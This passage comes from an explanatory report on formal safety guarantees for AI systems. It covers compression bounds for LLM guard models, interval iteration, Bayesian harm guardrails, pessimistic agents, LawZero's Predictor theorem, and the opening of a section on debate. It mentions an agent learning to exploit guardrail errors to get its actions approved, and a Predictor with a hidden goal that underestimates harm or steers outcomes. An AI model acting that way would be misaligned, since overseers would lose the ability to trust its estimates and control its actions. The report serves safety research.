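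*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* avoids this by making the learned part of a model tiny. The researchers started with existing guard models, which decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe, and trained an adjustment to each. The most compact adjustment for an eight-billion-parameter model is one two-bit number for each of 32 layers plus a 16-bit scale, or 80 bits in total. LoRA, a standard method of fine-tuning, needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, a set of 300,567 labelled examples.

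The LoRA bounds were vacuous. For the compact adjustments, a sharper version of the formula gave upper bounds of 16.9% to 22.6% on the BeaverTails error, depending on the guard model. In tests, the compact judges' error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher. The guarantee also requires that the original guard model doesn't depend on the certification data. BeaverTails has been public since 2023, and the bound wouldn't hold for a guard model already trained on those examples.

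An ordinary test often gives a better certificate. The smallest data set in the study has 792 examples. An 80-bit adjustment takes about 91 bits once its description includes a way to mark where it ends, and by the formula above this adds 20 percentage points to the training error. If the developers kept half the examples for testing, they would add only six points to the test error, whatever the size of the adjustment. However, the compression bound lets them train on every example and helps explain why simple adjustments generalise well.

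*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses interval arithmetic instead of compression. In one experiment, the researchers trained a final layer on top of small language models to detect hate speech. The bounds become looser in deeper networks, as bounds from interval arithmetic generally do. The researchers also tried an older formula for comparison, but it repeatedly gave figures that weren't valid bounds.

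### Generalisation bounds for whole language models

Sanae Lotfi and others published the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, with up to about 800 million parameters, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They counted each document as one example, so they had to compress the models so severely that the models generated ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted tokens instead. Tokens in a document aren't independent, but the difference between the loss on a token and its expected loss given the preceding text averages zero, which is enough to prove a similar bound.

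They applied it to published LLaMA2 models with two bits per weight, using a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The table gives upper bounds on how often a model's first choice for the next token is wrong, and on its loss in bits per token.

| Model | Bound on wrong first choices | Bound on loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.5% | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 47.9% | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 58.3% | 6.39 |
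| Random guessing | 99.99% | 14.97 |

The largest model has the weakest bound because its description is ten times as long as the smallest model's, while the amount of data is the same. By the formula, description length accounts for about 20 of the 58 percentage points in the largest model's bound, compared with about six in LLaMA2-7B's.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) lets the training data grow with the model, at 20 tokens per parameter, and derives a bound that accounts for how much the loss varies between tokens. On Pythia models, a family with public training data, the bounds improve as the models grow. In a typical case, with three bits per weight, the expected loss is at most 1.8 nats per token above the training loss of about 2. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 14%.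 The bound guarantees a typical probability of at least 2%, compared with 0.002% for random guessing among 50,000 tokens.

None of these bounds is close to a safety property. The bound of Lotfi and colleagues applies when next tokens are redrawn for texts already in the data set, so it doesn't extend to new conversations. It also limits only a model's loss in predicting text. A model that accurately predicts bomb-making instructions has a low loss on them, and the bound doesn't rule out that it will write them for anyone who asks. The chat versions of LLaMA2 have weaker bounds than the original models because training for dialogue makes them worse at predicting ordinary text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on the quality of what a model generates may be more relevant than one on its loss.

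### The three methods compared

Conformal risk control can limit, on average, how often the delivery robot's camera system overlooks people. A compression bound can limit this rate with 95% confidence, but an error of 17%, the best figure for the safety judges on BeaverTails, would be about six times the permitted 2.7%. Smoothing can show that no slight alteration to a particular image will hide a particular person from the camera system, but it doesn't limit how often the system overlooks people.

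| Method | What it certifies | What the probability is over | Main assumption | Typical strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The smoothed classifier's answer to one input, for every change shorter than R | The noise drawn during certification | The attacker's change is shorter than R | 99.9% confidence, with R at most 3.8σ for 100,000 samples |
| Conformal prediction and risk control | The miss rate of a margin or set, or an average loss | The calibration data and the new case together | Calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable | 80% to 95% coverage on average, possibly much lower in some groups |
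| PAC-Bayes and compression bounds | A model's average error on new data | The training data | Independent examples (or, for text, fixed contexts), and a coding scheme chosen before seeing the data | At most 17% to 23% error for safety judges on BeaverTails, and 47.5% for LLaMA2-7B's next token |

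## Estimates that converge with more computation

Many verifiers never finish their calculation but return an estimate that improves the longer they run, so the user has to decide when to stop. Convergence alone gives no information about the error at that point, while a convergence rate bounds it in advance. A third kind of guarantee is an upper bound on the true risk that holds whenever the user stops the program.

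The "true risk" is the risk in the world model. More computation can't correct a wrong model, which takes data.

### Iterating from zero and from one

Value iteration applies the delivery robot's two equations over and over. One cycle puts the current *c* into the equation for *n* and the result into the equation for *c*, which amounts to

new c = 0.001 + 0.099 × old c

Starting from zero, *c* rises to 0.001, then 0.001099, then 0.0011088. After *k* cycles it equals the probability that the robot collides in one of its first *k* encounters, so it is always below the true value of 1/901, which also counts later encounters. It can therefore show that a robot exceeds a safety limit, but not that it stays within one. After two cycles *c* is above 0.001, so the robot violates a limit of 0.001. But a tool that stops when a cycle changes *c* by less than 0.0001 returns 0.001099 and would wrongly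 approve this robot for a limit of 0.0011.

*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) solves this problem by running the same iteration a second time, starting from one. This counts every unfinished trip as a collision, so the values decrease towards the true value and never drop below it.

| Cycles | Starting from zero | Starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
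| 2 | 0.001099 | 0.0109 |
| 3 | 0.0011088 | 0.00208 |
| 4 | 0.00110977 | 0.00121 |
| 5 | 0.00110986 | 0.00112 |

The user can stop at any row and still have a valid upper bound. The fourth row matches the bounds from sound value iteration. The gap between the columns is the probability that the trip is still under way, which is 0.099ⁿ after n cycles. The user can calculate in advance from this convergence rate that five cycles determine the risk to within 0.00001.

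The upper values also form a supermartingale certificate. After four cycles they are 0.00121 for Clear and 0.0121 for Near, and a checker can confirm the certificate by applying the equations once more and checking that neither value rises.

Richard Bellman described value iteration in 1957. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), model checkers had no stopping rule with a guarantee, even for simple probabilities like the robot's, until two groups independently added converging upper bounds. One of Haddad and Monmege's examples shows how badly the older stopping rule can fail. It amounts to a robot starting in the middle of a corridor, with a staircase ten steps to the left and a charging point ten steps to the right. The first step goes left or right with equal probability. Each later move takes the robot one step further out with probability 1/2 and otherwise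 returns it to the middle. By symmetry, half of all trips end at the staircase.

With a tolerance of 0.001, the model checker PRISM stopped after ten steps, gave the probability as 0.000977 and reported that the iteration had converged. The correct answer is 0.5. A stopping rule based on relative changes gave 0.198 after 780 steps. Interval iteration took 10,548 steps and returned the range from 0.4995 to 0.5005. Baier, Klein and colleagues tested a similar example with 41 states in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*. The correct answer was also 0.5, but PRISM returned 0.1943 and another tool, MRMC, returned 0.

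### When the upper bound stays at one

The downward iteration doesn't always converge to the right value. Suppose the robot may also stand still in Clear for as long as it likes. The highest possible risk then satisfies

c = max(0.1 × n, c)

Starting from one, *c* stays at one forever, because standing still copies the old value. The bound is valid but useless.

An end component is a set of states in which the system can remain forever, given suitable actions. Goal and Collision are harmless examples, since their values are fixed. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) states that the downward iteration can converge to the wrong limit only if there are other end components. The original robot has no others, because every step from Clear or Near may end the trip.

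Haddad and Monmege remove the problem before iterating. To compute the highest risk, they merge each end component into one state and delete the actions that never leave it. If no action leaves the merged state, the system can't reach the bad state from there, so the merged state's risk is zero. For the robot, this deletes the option of standing still and restores the values in the table.

The problem is harder if the world model treats people as opponents who choose their actions at the same time as the robot. The best strategy may then be random, as in rock-paper-scissors, and merging states no longer works. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) gives the first sound stopping rule for such games. It finds the sets of states where play could get stuck and lowers their upper bounds to the best value attainable on leaving.

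### Slow rates and rounded numbers

Haddad and Monmege also proved a general convergence rate for models without troublesome end components. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability, and let I be a number of steps within which the system has some chance of reaching a final state, wherever it starts and whatever it does. The gap between the bounds is then at most ε after

I × log ε / log(1 − η^I)

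steps, with the quotient rounded up. For the delivery robot, I = 1 and η = 0.01, so the formula allows 917 steps for a gap of 0.0001. The actual number is eight, or two per cycle. For the corridor, the formula allows about 71,000 steps instead of 10,548. If a model had I = 20 and η = 0.01, the formula would allow more than 10⁴² steps for a gap of 0.001. A proven rate can therefore be as useless in practice as convergence alone. Interval iteration avoids this difficulty because the user can see the actual gap at every step.

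The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but practical tools round their results. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) wrote a version that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as the table does. They proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that its bounds are valid after any number of steps. With rounding, they could no longer prove that the bounds meet, but the gap fell below one in a million on all 49 test problems, which had between a million and 100 million states. The program was about as fast as unverified ones.

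Such proofs are worth the effort, because even methods with published soundness proofs can contain errors. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that affects one of 78 benchmark models. Their guarantee still depends on unverified code that reads the model and removes its end components.

### Bounds on a language model's answers

*BEAVER* computes the same kind of bounds for language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Like the method of Nazeri and colleagues, it explores the tree of possible answers to a prompt and adds up the probabilities of the unacceptable ones, which gives a lower bound on the risk. Adding the probability of all unresolved sequences to this sum gives an upper bound. To narrow the gap quickly, it always extends the most probable unresolved sequence, and each extension takes one run of the model.

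The method found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier with the same budget. Proving that a prompt is safe can take much longer. For example, if the most likely token has a probability of 90% at every position, the most likely 200-token answer has a probability of only 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so checking that answer hardly lowers the upper bound.

The paper proves that no method can resolve every sequence above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model. But this threshold applies to each sequence separately, so the gap remains wide if billions of sequences below the threshold together make up most of the total probability.

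### Markov chain Monte Carlo and mixing time

Value iteration stores a number for every state, which is impossible for a detailed model of a building full of people. Verifiers can instead estimate the risk from independent simulated trips. As the number of trips N grows, the estimate converges to the true risk, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Each further correct digit therefore takes 100 times as many trips, whereas interval iteration gains about one digit per cycle for the delivery robot.

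Sometimes engineers know how likely one arrangement of people is relative to another but can't directly draw independent samples with the right probabilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo instead generates arrangements by a random walk. It starts from any arrangement, repeatedly proposes a small change, such as moving one person, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes the long-run frequencies correct.

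Two limit theorems justify this. If the walk can get from any arrangement to any other, its running average converges to the true average. If the influence of the starting point also fades quickly enough, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, though usually with a larger constant than for independent samples, because successive arrangements resemble each other. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the probability of every event is close to its correct value, wherever the walk started. The user cannot determine from either theorem whether a particular run has been long enough.

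For example, in the building where the robot collides only during the trade fair, the fair takes place on one day in 100 and the average risk is 0.005. A sampler that adds or removes one person at a time can reach the fair only through half-full buildings, which hardly ever occur. Suppose it crosses from ordinary days to the fair with a probability of one in a million per step, and back with a probability of 99 in a million. In the long run, it spends the correct 1% of its time at the fair.

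A run of 10,000 steps that starts on an ordinary day has a 99% chance of never reaching the fair, in which case its estimate stays at zero. Engineers often compare several runs to check for convergence, but five such runs have a 95% chance of all giving zero. An estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about 200 million steps, compared with about 10,000 independently drawn days.

A short mixing time doesn't rule out this failure. Mixing time is commonly defined as the number of steps until the probability of every event is within 0.25 of its correct value. If the sampler moves quickly among ordinary days, its mixing time is only about 14,000 steps, although it takes a million steps on average to find the fair. Missing the fair counts as an error of only 0.01, regardless of how many people the robot would hit there.

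Some bounds apply after a finite time. In *Convergence of a Sequential Monte Carlo algorithm towards multimodal distributions on Rd* (2025), one step of the proof limits a random walk's distance from its target distribution after time T to a constant times e^(−λT/2). The constant depends on the starting point, and λ is the spectral gap, which measures how fast the starting point stops affecting the walk. To use such a bound, engineers need a proven lower limit on λ, which they can't get from a run that has missed part of the target distribution.

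### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the need to cross between distant regions. It starts with many samples, called particles, from a distribution that is easy to sample, and then moves through a series of distributions towards the true one. At each stage it reweights the particles, copies those with high weights, drops many with low weights, and moves the remaining particles by some random steps.

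In the building example, the first distribution could make the fair as likely as an ordinary day. About 500 of 1,000 particles would then start at the fair, and reweighting would gradually reduce that number to about ten. No particle would have to pass through a half-full building.

*Convergence Bounds for Sequential Monte Carlo on Multimodal Distributions using Soft Decomposition* (2024) notes that most guarantees for sequential Monte Carlo assume fast mixing across all regions. Its own bounds depend on mixing within regions, as do those in *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators on Multimodal Target Distributions* (2022). *Error Bounds for Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for Multimodal Distributions* (2015) covers the case where particles never move between regions and the spectral gap is zero.

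These results help only if the initial particles include every important region. If a dangerous arrangement has a probability of one in 10,000 under the initial distribution, 1,000 particles have a 90% chance of missing it. The user also has to prove bounds on the mixing times within regions for the specific model.

### Covering every possible input

Dalrymple and colleagues describe one level of verifier as a system that, given unlimited time, "would eventually literally cover every possible input". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, and a billion computers that each tested a billion prompts per second would need about 3 × 10⁶⁸ years to test them all. A program that tries all prompts in alphabetical order has the same guarantee. If a model samples its words at random, even testing every prompt once wouldn't show that it is safe, because a prompt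 that gets a harmless answer the first time may get a harmful one the next.

However, a coverage formula limits the risk only if it measures the probability of meeting an untested input in use, rather than the number of untested inputs. For example, after four cycles of interval iteration, infinitely many of the delivery robot's possible routes remain unexamined, but their total probability is less than 0.0001. If the probability of meeting an untested input is 0.001 and the system is safe on all other inputs, the risk is at most 0.001. This bound fails if an attacker chooses the inputs.

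### The definition of an anytime verifier

An anytime verifier gives a usable answer whenever the user stops it. The footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues that seems to have its inclusion the wrong way round requires that

V(π, m, t) ⊆ V(π, m, t′) whenever t ≤ t′

Interval iteration does the opposite, so the printed condition would exclude this verifier. For the delivery robot, the interval runs from 0.00110977 to 0.00121 after four cycles and from 0.00110986 to 0.00112 after five, so the later interval lies inside the earlier one.

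Besides reversing the inclusion, the definition should require the intervals to shrink to the true value. Without this requirement, a program can satisfy both versions by always returning the interval from 0 to 0.0005, although the robot's true risk lies outside it. A program can also satisfy both by always returning the interval from 0 to 1, which gives no information.

The footnote also permits verifiers that use random samples. Ordinary confidence intervals don't qualify, because a later interval need not lie inside an earlier one. The imaginary bets from sequential testing can solve this. The tester runs a separate bet against every possible collision rate and permanently discards a rate when the wealth from its bet reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the true rate has at least a 95% chance of never being discarded. The set of remaining rates can only shrink, so the tester may stop after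 any trip. This works for independent simulated trips, but not for the trade-fair sampler, whose successive days are nearly identical.

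## Bayesian bounds on harm that tighten with more data

Engineers have to observe the delivery robot's close encounters with people to learn whether it collides in 1% or 2% of them, because computation alone isn't enough. Bayesian statistics uses such observations to give each possible world model, or hypothesis, a probability. Each hypothesis starts with a prior, its probability before any data. Its posterior, the probability after the data, is the prior multiplied by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to 1.

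In a February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed basing safety bounds on this method. He objected that common training methods can settle on one explanation of the data when others also fit. An AI system that considers all the explanations that fit can take into account those that predict harm.

### Two hypotheses about the robot

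Suppose *q*, the probability of a collision from Near, is either 0.01 or 0.02, and engineers consider both equally likely. They then observe 200 encounters with two collisions. Compared with q = 0.01, the hypothesis q = 0.02 makes this record less probable by a factor of

(0.02/0.01)² × (0.98/0.99)¹⁹⁸ = 4 × 0.134 = 0.54

The posterior for the worse hypothesis is therefore 0.54/1.54, or 35%.

The risk per trip is 0.0011 if *q* is 0.01 and 0.0022 if *q* is 0.02. The average, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.0015, which meets the limit of 0.002. But if the engineers approve the robot based on this average, there is a 35% chance that its true risk exceeds the limit. If they use the cautious figure of 0.0022 instead, they can't approve the robot until they have more data.

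### The bound for independent data

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply this caution to a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks those that are too risky. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Acting on the committee's highest estimate of harm is always safe, but one member with an implausible theory could then block every action, so the guardrail also has to account for how plausible each theory is.

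The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The hypotheses must be distinct and form a finite or countable list, which must include the true hypothesis with a prior above zero. Under these conditions the posterior of the true hypothesis converges to 1, a property called posterior consistency, which Joseph Doob proved in 1949. The guardrail picks the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as its bound. After some number of observations, the bound is never below the true probability of harm.

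The proof takes one line. Write P and h for the posterior and the probability of harm, with the subscript *t* for the true hypothesis and *c* for the cautious one. Once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior,

P_t × h_c ≥ P_c × h_c ≥ P_t × h_t

The first step uses P_t ≥ P_c, and the second holds because the cautious hypothesis has the largest product. Dividing by P_t gives h_c ≥ h_t.

For the robot, the products are 0.00072 for q = 0.01 and 0.00077 for q = 0.02. The guardrail therefore uses the worse hypothesis, q = 0.02, and blocks the trip. It does so whenever that hypothesis has a posterior probability above about one third.

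However, nobody knows N, and before N the bound can be wrong. If *q* is 0.02, there is a 9% chance that 200 encounters include at most one collision. The guardrail would then select *q* = 0.01 and approve the robot. The result is therefore an asymptotic guarantee without a rate. Bengio and colleagues indicate how to get a rate under further assumptions, since each observation shifts the odds towards the truth by a fixed amount on average. If *q* is 0.01, the odds on 0.02 typically halve about every 220 encounters.

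### The bound for dependent data

A learning agent changes its behaviour over time, so its observations aren't independent. The second result allows each observation to depend on everything before it. The posterior of the true hypothesis may then never approach 1, for instance because another hypothesis predicts the same observations. But with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never drops below δ times the hypothesis's prior.

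This follows from Ville's inequality. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. Suppose that the prior is 1/2, so W starts at 2, and that the true collision probability *q* is 0.02 per encounter. A collision raises the posterior to 2/3 and lowers W to 1.5. A safe encounter raises W to 2.0102. The expected value of W after one encounter is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 2.0102 = 2, so W doesn't rise on average. The probability that W ever reaches 40, which corresponds to a posterior of 2.5%, is at most 2/40, or 5%.

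The guardrail ranks the hypotheses from highest to lowest posterior. It keeps each hypothesis whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis it keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is valid at all times and for every proposed action.

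With equal priors and δ = 5%, α must be just below 0.025. The table shows the resulting bounds on the robot's risk per trip for several possible records.

| Encounters | Collisions | Posterior for q = 0.02 | Average risk | Bound for independent data | Bound for dependent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.0017 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| 200 | 0 | 12% | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |
| 200 | 2 | 35% | 0.0015 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
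| 1,000 | 10 | 4.2% | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 2.3% | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |

Approval takes longer under the second rule, but its 95% confidence applies from the first trip. The robot is approved after about 11,000 trips, fewer than ordinary testing would typically need, because of the assumption that *q* can only be 0.01 or 0.02.

With more hypotheses, α has to be much smaller. Suppose describing the true world model takes 1,000 bits and each bit halves the prior. Then α must be below 5 × 10⁻³⁰³, and the guardrail has to keep almost any hypothesis that the data don't contradict. Where data can distinguish the hypotheses, halving α adds only about 220 encounters before q = 0.02 drops out. But a hypothesis about a situation that has never occurred stays in the set indefinitely.

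Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require finding this set. The bound is the largest product of posterior and harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. After two collisions in 200 encounters, it is 0.00077/0.025, or 0.031, which is 14 times the cautious figure. The bound can exceed 1 if the prior is small, which makes it uninformative.

### The exploding slot machine

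The researchers tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see a string of ten zeros and ones describing each arm. An arm's average reward is the number of positions at which both its string and a hidden string have a 1, and each pull adds random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts 25 pulls, unless the guardrail blocks every arm. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm, so an agent that seeks high rewards also risks explosions.

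There are 1,024 possible hidden strings, all equally likely at the start. Over 10,000 episodes, the researchers compared the two cautious rules with a guardrail that uses the posterior average and one that is given the hidden string. They also varied the highest risk the guardrails allowed.

- The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when it permitted only small risks, but many at a limit of 10% per pull. Twenty-five pulls at exactly that risk would end in an explosion 93% of the time.
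- The average had no explosions at strict limits. At looser ones it had many, and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- With α close to 0, the rule for dependent data blocked almost every pull, so the agent rarely caused an explosion and earned little. With α close to 1 it blocked few pulls, and explosions were frequent.
- With α in between, this rule did about as well as the average, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward.
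- The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the other rule with a low α, although its assumptions didn't hold.

A 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The useful settings therefore have no meaningful guarantee. In a further test without blocking, the bound was valid more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

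### Missing hypotheses, sensors and deadlock

Both theorems require the true hypothesis to be on the list, and every method that relies on a world model has the same difficulty. If *q* is really 0.03, the posterior settles on 0.02 and the guardrail computes a risk of 0.0022 when the true risk is 0.0033. The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The posterior swings forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other.

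The bound also requires computing the posterior, which is infeasible for rich sets of hypotheses. The paper suggests training a neural network to estimate it, possibly with help from Monte Carlo methods, and finding the cautious hypothesis in a similar way. It also suggests using partial hypotheses that cover only what matters for a decision, much as people imagine what could go wrong. The theorems don't account for the network's errors. An agent that learns to get its actions approved might exploit those errors, and the paper lists this among its open problems.

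Each hypothesis has to include a definition of harm, and data may not be able to correct that definition. Suppose the robot reports collisions with a sensor in its bumper. Under one hypothesis harm means hitting someone, and under another it means that the sensor records a hit. While the sensor works, both predict the same data, so their relative weights never change. If it fails, its records shift weight to the second hypothesis, which is wrong. A small α helps because the guardrail then keeps both hypotheses as long as the sensor works. If the first hypothesis also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the robot's first attempt to tamper. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn a safety rule in ordinary language into a harm variable.

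The guardrail can also cause deadlock. At a posterior of 35%, it forbids the robot's trips, so the robot has no more encounters and the posterior stays at 35%. Bengio and colleagues give no upper limit on how much their method can overestimate risk. They suggest using a mentor, a person or trusted system that demonstrates harmless behaviour, citing earlier work on agents that can't safely learn by trial and error.

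### Regret bounds and irreversible mistakes

Learning theorists usually measure progress by regret, which is how much less total reward a learner gets than the best policy would. A typical theorem shows that regret after T steps grows more slowly than T, for example like √T, so the average loss per step tends to zero. This guarantee still permits a catastrophe, because a single large loss barely changes the average over a long run. If a fatal collision counts as a loss of 1,000 units, it adds only 0.001 per trip to the average over a million trips, and less with every further trip.

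Engineers could instead score a catastrophe as the loss of all future reward. Regret then grows in proportion to T, and no learner can avoid this in every environment. Suppose the robot faces two identical doors, one leading to its goal and the other to a staircase that destroys it. It can tell them apart only by trying one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most regret theorems exclude such traps by assuming that the learner can recover from every mistake.

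Requiring an agent to achieve the best possible long-run performance increases the danger. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), such an agent must keep trying everything. Unless its rewards stay nearly maximal forever, it eventually either causes each conceivable event, including its own destruction, or loses the ability to cause it.

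*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a stricter measure. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner's score, the product of these payoffs, should stay close to a mentor's. This requires the total extra risk, not just the average, to go to zero as the planned number of steps, T, grows. An extra risk of 1% on each of 10,000 steps gives a total regret of 100, which equals √T and would satisfy the usual standard, yet the chance of avoiding catastrophe on all of them is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

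Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner must either ask its mentor for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm whose regret and share of steps spent asking for help both go to zero when the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already designed an agent that avoids catastrophes nobody has defined. At each step it does the following:

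1. It ranks its world models by posterior and takes the most probable ones until they cover a share β of the total, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case reward over those models.
3. It draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its posteriors. If the mentor would do better there by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case reward of every policy is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

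Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the robot driving down the stairs. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c w)

Here *w* is the prior of the true world model, and *cw* is the prior of a particular copy of it. The copy differs only in that all rewards after E are zero. Until E happens, the copy makes the same predictions as the true model, so its posterior stays *c* times as large. By the argument about W above, the true model's posterior probably never falls far. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the agent's models, and in the worst case driving down the stairs earns nothing. The agent therefore chooses something else or asks the mentor. The designers never have to mention stairs, but the agent's world models must be allowed enough computation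 to check whether E has happened.

In the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. Neither result gives a convergence rate, although the safety bound holds for as long as the agent runs. A 99% guarantee can require extreme pessimism, with β at 0.9999999 if *w* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.01. Cohen and Hutter say that running the agent is intractable unless its class of models is very simple. The theorem also gives no protection against repeating a disaster that has already happened, and it depends on the mentor not causing one. A long initial period under the mentor's control would effectively increase *w*, so the agent would need less pessimism.

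### LawZero's theorem and its plans

Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts events but has no preference about which ones happen. In LawZero's design, one component generates ideas and a neutral estimator, called the Predictor, assesses them. LawZero released a theorem about the Predictor in July 2026.

The theorem addresses a different danger from the 2024 bounds. Training might produce a Predictor with a hidden goal, which underestimates harm whenever this serves the goal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after a guardrail has filtered them, raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers. They sort all possible Predictors by their loss, meaning their distance from the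 correct posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is that the dangerous share at each level after training is at most C × R, so any average over the levels is too. If, at every level, at most one in a billion random Predictors is dangerous and training raises this share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million.

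Those two figures are invented, because nobody can calculate C or R in practice. The paper acknowledges this but argues that both are small. In one example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a chatbot, and serious harm results only if it misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, likewise argues that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

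That number depends almost entirely on independence. If a single flaw makes a Predictor underestimate every risk of this kind, the share could be near 1%. Bengio and colleagues reply that such broad errors tend to move a Predictor to a different level of loss. But R is the largest share at *any* level, so those Predictors still count.

The case for a small C rests on "consequence invariance", which means that training never favours a Predictor because of what its answers bring about. The paper illustrates why this matters with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The announced prediction sets the probability of an upward move, within limits, so many different predictions would come true. A Predictor could therefore steer the number towards 5 without ever making a false prediction. A consequence-invariant one can't, because it must treat up and down as mirror images, though it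 could still steer towards 0. The paper proves that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant, but not that a network trained this way will be.

An honest Predictor can also be wrong. The theorem measures danger by the posterior rather than the true probability of harm, and it does not cover mistakes caused by too little data. The guardrail in this design uses the posterior average, with a threshold that developers are supposed to set conservatively, instead of searching for the most cautious plausible hypothesis. For the delivery robot, it would start from a posterior average of 0.0015, even if the true risk is 0.0022.

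Much of the rest is still a plan. The training data must distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and the paper specifies what a program that makes this distinction must achieve but doesn't supply one. It assumes the Predictor converges to the posterior and leaves the effects of finite computation to later work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the case rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee, but also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which the theorem doesn't show. The proposed experiments would train many Predictors and look for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

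## Debate between AI systems: guarantees that hold if training converges

People may be unable to check the answers of an AI system that knows more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a training method for this case, called debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. The designers try to choose rules that make honest answers the best strategy. If they succeed, the system is guaranteed to answer correctly, provided that training finds this strategy.

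### A million steps and one human judgement

Suppose an AI system reviews 1,048,576 video clips of the delivery robot and reports that it came too close to someone in 3,120 of them. Nobody has time to watch all the clips. A second system disputes the total. Researchers usually call the two sides Alice and Bob, and they can settle the dispute like this:

1. Alice states the running total after half the clips.
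2. Bob compares it with his own count. If the two differ, Alice has made a mistake in the first half. If they agree, the mistake is in the second half.
3. They repeat this with the half that contains the mistake, then with half of that, and so on.
4. After 20 rounds, one clip is left. Alice has given a total before it and a total after it, and the judge watches the clip to see whether the difference is right.

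If Alice's final total is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest Bob will find one. If Alice has counted correctly, Bob can only lead the judge to a correct step. The human judge therefore needs to make only one judgement to settle a dispute about a million of them.

### What doubly-efficient debate requires

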